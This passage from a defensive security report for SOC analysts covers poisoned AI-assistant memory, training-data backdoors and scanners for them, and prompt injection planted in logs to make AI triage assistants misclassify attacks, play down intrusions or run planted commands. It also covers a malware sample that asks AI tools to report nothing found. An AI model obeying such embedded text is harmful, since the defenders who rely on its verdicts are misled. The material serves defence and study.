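She should restore the earlier version and rebuild the search index, which may still contain the altered passage. She should also check everything else the same account edited.

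### Poisoned memory

Companies are already trying to poison AI assistants' memory. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts, in links sent by email, that tried to plant a lasting instruction, such as to remember a company as a trusted source. Many were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The prompts came from 31 companies, all real businesses promoting themselves, including one security vendor. Microsoft counted attempts, so the figures don't show how many assistants saved the instruction.

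A SOC can search for such links in email, chat messages and records of clicks. Microsoft's sample queries look for links to AI assistants that include a prompt with words such as "remember" or "trusted". The queries cover at most the last 30 days, so they would miss a click from six weeks ago even if the assistant still follows the instruction.

An assistant can also save an instruction to memory without acting on it immediately. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) gave agents a series of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. They planted one hostile instruction in a tool result during the first task and tracked it through five memory systems. Four of the systems stored the instruction in some form in nearly every run, and the fifth did so in 61%. The agents carried it out immediately in only 21% to 25% of runs. An analyst who confirms that an assistant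 did not act on a hostile ticket therefore still has to check the assistant's memory.

| Memory system | Later tasks in which the attack worked | Same, with wording tuned to the system | Retrievals of poison that included copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21% | 44% | 40% |
| Memora | 20% | 30% | 38% |
| Letta | 15% | 46% | 23% |
| Mem0 | 8% | 21% | 22% |
| Graphiti | 8% | 9% | 18% |

The last column, for the untuned wording, matters most for clean-up. When an agent acts on a poisoned memory, it may save a note about what it did, and that note also contains the instruction. Deleting only the original entry would leave those copies in place. With the tuned wording, copies were involved in 37% to 63% of retrievals.

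These agents started with empty memories, so the results probably overstate the danger to an assistant that has been in use for months. In a harder test, the researchers mixed tasks from all four areas and first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations. The attack then worked in at most about 5% of later tasks. It never worked on Letta, which tuned attacks had affected most in the table, so the table alone isn't enough for a buyer to choose a memory system.

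If the harmful entry isn't obvious, software can look for it by experiment. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) removes one retrieved memory at a time, replays the harmful request and records whether the harm disappears. It also scores how far each memory contradicts similar ones, then combines the two scores and deletes the worst entries. In one test, planted memories made a shopping agent using GPT-4o buy a particular brand of toothbrush 83% of the time. The attack never worked after MemAudit's deletions, but it worked 87% of the time after random deletion of the same number of entries.

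That result depended on the weight Tan and colleagues chose for the replay score, which was 0.6. At 0.4 or 0.8, the attack still worked 19% to 40% of the time, depending on the task and model, and a SOC facing an unfamiliar attack wouldn't know which weight to pick. The method also broke down once about a quarter of the memories were poisoned, because removing one left others that supported the same behaviour. In that case, Tan and colleagues suggest rolling back the whole memory.

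Much of this investigation would be unnecessary if every memory entry recorded the session and text that led to it, because the analyst could then delete everything that came from the hostile ticket. Digital signatures on entries help less. They expose entries written without permission, but *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) points out that they miss poison the agent saves through its own authorised route, as the support assistant would. Saving less also helps. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that agents designed to write and retrieve memories more aggressively were easier to exploit.

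### Poisoned training data

The largest experiment on poisoning training data shows that an attacker may need few poisoned documents. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The study was by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when their training data included 250 such documents, but not when it included 100.

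The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but that did not protect them. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

The experiment doesn't show that anyone has poisoned a commercial model this way. The researchers put the documents straight into the training data, so they did not test whether an attacker could get them past a developer's filters. They also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Teaching a model to approve refunds or send out a particular link may take more examples than teaching it to produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour.

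A second part of the study is closer to the router company's situation. The researchers took finished models and trained them further, or fine-tuned them, on clean examples mixed with poisoned ones that taught the models to answer harmful requests after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. A company that retrains on its tickets therefore can't rely on tickets from honest customers to dilute the hostile ones.

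Spot checks are weak protection too. If 250 of 100,000 tickets were poisoned, an employee who read 200 at random would have about a 39% chance of seeing at least one, and might not recognise it.

Data lineage, a record of where each training example came from and which version of the data each model was trained on, is more useful. If the analyst finds a ticket that pairs the odd phrase with an approved refund, she can use lineage to list the other tickets from the same account and every model trained on them. Without it, the company may not know which older models are safe to return to.

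Attackers can also change the model itself, which Kiribuchi and colleagues treat as a separate attack from poisoning its data. To guard against this, anas_hadidi recommends hashing the model's files, signing the packages, and checking the hashes and signatures while the system runs. A changed hash shows that the file is no longer the one the company approved, but a model poisoned before approval will still have a matching hash.

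### Searching a model for a backdoor

Several teams have tried to find backdoors by examining the finished model. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested detection methods on about 800 poisoned models in six sizes, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The simplest method worked best. The researchers added each of about 24,000 random tokens (words or parts of words) to about 150 prompts, then ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack.

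That result is limited because the researchers had included the real trigger among the candidates. An investigator would have to guess the trigger, and a list of single tokens wouldn't contain a long, unusual phrase. The method also requires knowing which behaviour to look for, and takes about 3.6 million prompts per model. Many high-ranking candidates were ordinary jailbreaks. On one model, 97% of random tokens produced the bad behaviour, so ranking first didn't help identify the trigger. Methods that built a trigger step by step from the model's internal calculations never found the real one.

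Security teams can use Microsoft's scanner without knowing a backdoor's trigger or behaviour in advance. Microsoft (2026) explains that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. The scanner feeds the model the special markers that normally structure a chat, which can make it repeat fragments of those examples. It then tests the fragments as possible triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Thirteen is a small sample, and a scanner with a 20% false positive rate would flag none of them about one time in 18.

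The scanner works best if the trigger always produces the same response, so a backdoor that inserts one phishing link should be easier to find than one that approves refunds in varied wording. Memorisation may also be a weak clue for some backdoors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that when a model with a Harry Potter backdoor wrote freely 512 times, only one output had anything to do with it. The paper tested only the sampling idea, not Microsoft's whole scanner.

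Other scanners examine the model's weights, or parameters. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, but attackers who adapt to the method can defeat it. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which combines weight analysis with other tests, labelled four of five poisoned models correctly. It marked the fifth as "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models, so a SOC could not rely on it to clear a model.

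Researchers planted the backdoors in all these tests, so the results don't measure how common backdoors are in public models. If they are very rare, most of a scanner's alarms could be false, as with prompt classifiers. A positive result is a reason to investigate further before announcing a compromise.

### Tracing a phishing link

Suppose Defender reports that the support assistant has sent a customer a link to a known phishing page that imitates the company's download page for firmware (router software). The link may have come from a poisoned document, a poisoned memory, an altered model or the customer herself. The analyst has the product team block the address in outgoing answers, then copies the logs. Her first check is the one that can confirm or rule out the most causes.

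| Order | Check | What it can identify | Who can usually do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search everything the model received in the session for the address | The customer's message, a document or a memory | SOC |
| 2 | Compare all conversations that contain the link | Whether the source is shared, and which questions bring it up | SOC |
| 3 | Repeat the question on an isolated copy, without memory and then without documents | A memory or document that the search missed | Developers |
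| 4 | Check the model's hash, and put the question to the previous version | An altered model | Machine learning engineers or the provider |

The first check is a text search, which takes minutes if the company stores the full input. If the address is in the customer's message, the customer may only have been asking whether the link was genuine. The analyst can then close the alert after confirming that the assistant didn't save the link to memory.

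If the company stores only users' messages, the second check becomes more important. A link that appears whenever customers ask about firmware suggests that the source is a help article on that subject. If the link appears with all sorts of questions, the source is more likely to be a shared memory, the system prompt or the model. This pattern is only a clue, because a memory can also apply to a single subject.

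In this case, the customer asked how to update her router, and the search finds the link's address in a memory note that instructs the assistant to send the link to anyone with a firmware question. To confirm the cause, a developer repeats the question on the isolated copy. The link appears in half of the replays with the note and in none of the ten replays without it. If the note made no difference, ten replays in a row without the link would happen about once in 1,000 attempts.

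The analyst still has to find out how the note got there. The memory log shows that the assistant wrote it six weeks earlier, while summarising a ticket that staff have since deleted. She searches the memory for the address and finds two more notes, which the assistant saved after sending the link to other customers. The developer deletes all three, and the company warns everyone who received the link.

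If the first search had found nothing, she would have looked for encoded versions of the address and for changes to the system prompt, which can produce the same symptom. The model becomes the most likely source only if the link still appears with memory and documents switched off and the system prompt unchanged. A wrong hash for the model file would then suggest that somebody replaced it. If the hash is right but the previous version doesn't produce the link, the latest retraining is the likely source. The engineers should search the training tickets for the address before they try a backdoor scanner, since they already know which link the model was trained to produce.

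### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Main cost | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delete or restore a document | A few minutes of an editor's time | Copies remain in other articles or in the search index |
| Clear the memory | The assistant forgets customers' genuine preferences | Deleting single entries misses copies, and the source can poison the memory again |
| Roll back the model | The company loses recent improvements and must retest the assistant | The older version is poisoned too, or the provider has withdrawn it |
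| Retrain the model | Computing, engineers' time and a full round of testing | The poisoned examples are still in the data |

The company should find the cause before it chooses an expensive remedy. Retraining would not have removed the three memory notes. If the evidence points to the model, rolling back to an earlier version is a reasonable temporary measure while engineers search the training data. But if the hostile tickets arrived a year ago and the company retrains every few months, several versions may contain the backdoor.

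Further training on clean data is cheaper than starting again from a clean model, but less certain to work. Souly and colleagues found that it slowly weakened one backdoor, and that the amount depended on how they had planted the backdoor. Removing parts of the model is riskier still. Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, the components that relate words to one another. A backdoor that switched off refusals then worked about half as often, but the models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by about a quarter. Another backdoor, which made answers negative, became stronger after they removed 90% of the model.

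Tests after the repair should check whether the agent still recognises the trigger, as well as whether it carries out the attack. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) measures these separately because recognition can remain after the harmful action has declined. A model that no longer sends the phishing link may still respond to the trigger in some other way.

### Whom the SOC has to call

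A SOC can usually read logs and block accounts, but it seldom has permission to edit help articles or the assistant's memory. It rarely has the training data, the computing power to test a model, or anyone who can interpret a backdoor scan. The analyst therefore needs to know who owns the help articles, which developers can inspect and restore the memory, and which engineers keep the training records. She also needs to involve the company's lawyers if customers have followed the link.

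Even the engineers may be unable to tell whether a downloaded model was poisoned. According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), people who download a public model typically can't inspect its training data or compare it with the original weights. If the model is hosted, the engineers don't have its files either, so they can't use Microsoft's scanner.

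The provider is then the only party that can investigate the model. The analyst should send it the exact input and answer, the times and the results of the replays. She should ask which model version handled the requests, whether that version had changed, and whether other customers have reported the same link. If they have, and they don't share the router company's documents or memory, the fault is probably on the provider's side.

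## AI assistants that triage alerts containing attackers' text

Tracing a phishing link or a leaked ticket mostly involves looking things up, and some SOCs now give that work to a language model. An AI triage assistant is an agent that reads an alert, searches the logs for related activity and writes a verdict, which an analyst accepts or rejects.

### From alert to verdict

Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou built SOC AI Companion after working as entry-level analysts in a university SOC, and they describe it in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*. The tool runs gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, on the SOC's own machines to keep sensitive data inside the network.

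One alert was for a computer on the network that had contacted an address linked to a backdoor. The assistant found the traffic in the logs, then looked up the domain on VirusTotal, a service that checks web addresses against many security products. Seventeen of 95 products flagged it. The assistant used three more systems to find the computer's internal address, name and owner. It reported that the computer was probably compromised, recommended isolating it, and attached the evidence for an analyst to review.

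On another ticket, the assistant called a web request malicious because of the alert's title and the sender's poor reputation. An analyst reviewing the verdict told it to check the traffic itself, which turned out to be a request for an image with "Reverse" in its filename.

Banstola and colleagues timed themselves handling each of eight real tickets both by hand and with the assistant, and report that the assistant saved about 40% of their time. The saving depended heavily on the order, at 56% for the four tickets they had already solved by hand but only 4% for the four where they used the assistant first. On first attempts alone, they averaged 16 minutes by hand and 10 with the assistant, but these averages come from different tickets. The assistant probably saves time, but eight tickets handled by its own developers can't show how much.

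Elastic's own SOC splits alert triage among three agents. Ordinary database queries first collect the rule's investigation guide, the user's job details and analysts' reasons for closing the same rule's alerts over the past 30 days. One agent looks for patterns in those closures, another searches the logs and reaches a verdict, and the third writes a summary. Analysts receive the summary in Slack with a button that closes the case and marks the AI as correct.

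By Elastic's own figures, the verdicts now match analysts' closure reasons 92% of the time, up from 60%. But analysts see the verdict before they choose a reason, and agreeing takes one click. If an analyst accepts a wrong verdict, it counts as correct, and the agents treat it as true when they judge later alerts. Overall agreement can also be high even when the assistant misses attacks. Elastic gives the example of a rule that produces 48 false positives in 50 alerts. An assistant that always answered "false positive" would score 96% on that rule.

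Analysts using another vendor's product, Dropzone AI, worked 45% to 61% faster and were 22% to 29% more accurate in Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025). The study compared 148 security professionals with and without the product, according to Help Net Security's *Your SOC is tired, AI isn’t*, which describes the study as Dropzone's own. The alerts were simulated and had already been escalated, so the results don't show how often an assistant would wrongly close an alert at the first stage.

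### Wrongly closed alerts

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested that decision directly. They replayed four days of recorded activity through a SIEM and gave the same 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack, to five common agent designs, which had to find their own evidence. The best design wrongly closed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst closed 70.2%.

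These figures probably overstate the danger. Nearly all the attack alerts came from someone scanning a website for hidden pages and weaknesses, which a busy SOC might reasonably give low priority. The agents also used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 classified 98 of 100 alerts correctly and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 96, but the researchers supplied the relevant network recording with each alert. Better models and the supplied recordings could both have contributed to those scores.

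Finding the evidence was a weak point in Tsegai and colleagues' test. ReAct, the step-by-step design that SOC AI Companion also uses, closed 98.6% of attack alerts when it found no records and 30.3% when at least one search returned something. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing. Asking an agent to review its own verdict didn't help. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions this way but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones.

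Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system that closes an alert only if it finds evidence of a harmless explanation or has searched thoroughly enough. Separate agents challenge and judge each proposed verdict. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. It sent analysts 230 alerts, or 18.4% of the total, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other designs, but only 12 of the 230 were harmless. It cost about 11 cents per alert, compared with two cents for the cheapest design.

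A SOC might not need all of AIDA. On a subset of 300 alerts, its investigating agent alone caught as many attacks as the full system, while using less than a fifth of the computing, but it raised five false alarms instead of one.

### Evidence written for a language model

An attacker controls a few details of an ordinary alert, such as the username he tried, but the main evidence in a prompt injection alert is text he wrote to make a language model do something. If the analyst passes the ticket with the white text to a triage assistant, the hidden instruction reaches a second model, which may have access to far more than customers' tickets. This can happen even if the first attempt was blocked, as long as the alert contains a copy of the text.

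An instruction to email tickets may have no effect on an assistant without an email tool. But an attacker who expects an AI to read the alert can add an instruction addressed to it. *The Dark Side of Autonomy* (Nakajima, 2026) cites a malware sample containing a request for AI tools to report that they had found no malware.

LevelBlue, a security company, showed in 2025 that text in a web request could make an AI summary give the wrong source address for an attack. In a follow-up, the company made a summary list a payroll computer as the source of failed logins, which could keep an analyst busy with that computer while the attack continued elsewhere.

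In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how often such text works by adding it to synthetic attack logs and asking GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to classify the logs, summarise them or recommend a response. Plain commands to ignore previous instructions never got an attack classified as harmless. Text written as if by a security administrator often did, and text that imitated the end of the log and a finished verdict worked best when the model was summarising.

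| Safeguard | False authority, when classifying | Imitated verdict, when summarising | Average of all attacks and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 26.6% |
| Log fields marked as untrusted data | 15% | 75% | 17.3% |
| Marking, plus a filter for suspicious phrases | 22% | 27% | 13.2% |
| Marking, plus fixed output | 33% | 38% | 11.8% |

When an attack on a summary succeeded, the summary usually left out or played down the intrusion without calling it harmless, so software that looks only for the word "benign" would miss most successful attacks.

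Success rates vary widely between experiments. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 83.4% of attacks worked on average across three production models, and that 8.4% still worked after several defences were combined. *The blind sentinel* (Emerging Evaluations Project) reports a success rate of 16.1% across 2,250 runs on five small open models, but 60.4% when the model summarised ten log entries, one of them hostile. Analysts often narrow a search to a handful of suspicious entries, so the 16.1% average may be a poor guide to a real investigation.

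The consequences are worse if the assistant can act. Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, planted commands in cloud logs and gave eight models tools to investigate and fix problems. The models issued the planted command in between 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B) of trials. Microsoft's Prompt Shields flagged one of the 32 hostile texts and Google's filter flagged none, although both detected the same texts outside the logs. At the DEF CON conference in August 2026, researchers from the company Tenet showed a similar attack on agents connected to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry, which companies use to run and monitor their systems. The attack takes effect when a user asks the agent to review and fix errors, according to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*.

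All these experiments used ordinary logs or forensic data. An assistant that triages jailbreak and injection alerts would encounter attackers' text far more often, and nobody has yet measured how well such an assistant handles it.

### Flooding the queue

An attacker can also overwhelm the people who oversee the assistant. MITRE's entry for chaff data (AML.T0046) covers junk detections as well as flooding an agent with minor events or actions that need human approval, which wastes the reviewers' time.

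If someone sends the router company's support chat 10,000 crude jailbreaks, an analyst who spends 30 seconds on each alert needs 83 hours. A system with AIDA's costs could process them for about $1,100, which is a good argument for having one. However, the flood could mislead an assistant that learns from how analysts closed earlier alerts, as Elastic's does. After analysts have closed hundreds of junk alerts from one rule as harmless, the assistant could misjudge a real attack that triggers the same rule. Grouping similar alerts into one case before they enter the record of past closures would reduce this effect.

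Flooding may not be necessary. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC* lists "denial of analysis", where the agent can't reach any conclusion, among the possible results of hostile log text.

### What the safeguards cost

Marking evidence as quoted data takes little work, because developers only have to label each log field and tell the model not to take instructions from it. In Pandey and Bhujang's test, it stopped most attacks that falsely claimed authority but did little to protect summaries. It is worth doing, but a SOC shouldn't rely on it.

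Read-only tools give stronger protection. When Shah told the models to investigate without fixing anything, most stopped issuing the planted commands, but Llama still issued them in 30% of trials. A model without a tool for running commands can't run them, whatever it reads. A person or separate software then has to carry out containment. Read-only access doesn't stop leaks if the assistant can query outside services, because a hijacked assistant could put a customer's details into a web search.

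Nakajima found that restricting a forensic agent's permissions prevented harmful commands but did not protect its verdict, because the attacker could still hide evidence or cast suspicion on something innocent.

Fixed output fields limit what a hijacked assistant can write, but they also exclude detail that might help the analyst. In Nakajima's tests, attacks that hid evidence worked in 0% to 12% of trials when the request specified an exact format, and in up to 100% when the request was looser. The strict request also listed the steps of the investigation, and those may have helped as much as the format. Pandey and Bhujang's results are less encouraging, because a fixed field can still contain a wrong verdict.

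Human approval before closure takes more analyst time than any other safeguard, and it works only if the analyst checks the summary against the original log entry. A summary with a false source address looks the same as a correct one, so the screen should show the two side by side. One-click closure saves time largely by letting analysts skip that check. Elastic's analysts could reasonably use it for routine alerts, but a SOC should turn it off for alerts that contain an attacker's prompt.

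Checking a random sample of closed alerts takes less work and shows whether the assistant is getting worse. AIDA closed 1,017 alerts, seven of them wrongly. An analyst who rechecked 100 at random would have about a 52% chance of finding at least one of the seven. With the best of the five common designs, which wrongly closed 91, she would expect to find about eight. Sampling exposes a bad assistant quickly but is a poor way to catch a particular missed attack. The analyst should judge each alert before seeing the assistant's verdict.

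### Which decisions to delegate

The case for these assistants is strongest for alerts that nobody would otherwise read. A team of nine can't read tens of thousands of alerts a day, while AIDA took about 13 seconds per alert. An assistant also follows the investigation guide the same way at any hour, and developers can correct a recurring mistake once for everybody. Human triage is imperfect too, since Moosmann and colleagues' analysts often reached the right verdict for the wrong reason.

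But text that fools an assistant once may fool it again on every similar alert, perhaps at every company that uses the same product. Adding a second assistant helps only partly. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common designs, and all five missed the same 26 of the 225 attack alerts. Escalating every alert that any of the five escalated would have caught the other 199, but also sent analysts 143 harmless alerts. The five designs used the same model, so assistants built on different models might share fewer mistakes.

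For jailbreak and injection alerts, a SOC could let the assistant collect evidence and raise an alert's severity, but not lower it or close the alert. An attacker who fools the assistant can then waste an analyst's time but can't use it to dismiss the alert. Some alerts can still be closed automatically if the reason for closing them comes from a record the attacker can't write to. For example, if the leader of a security test has registered an account, a time window and the exact prompts, an ordinary database query can match all three against the alert without a language model reading the text.
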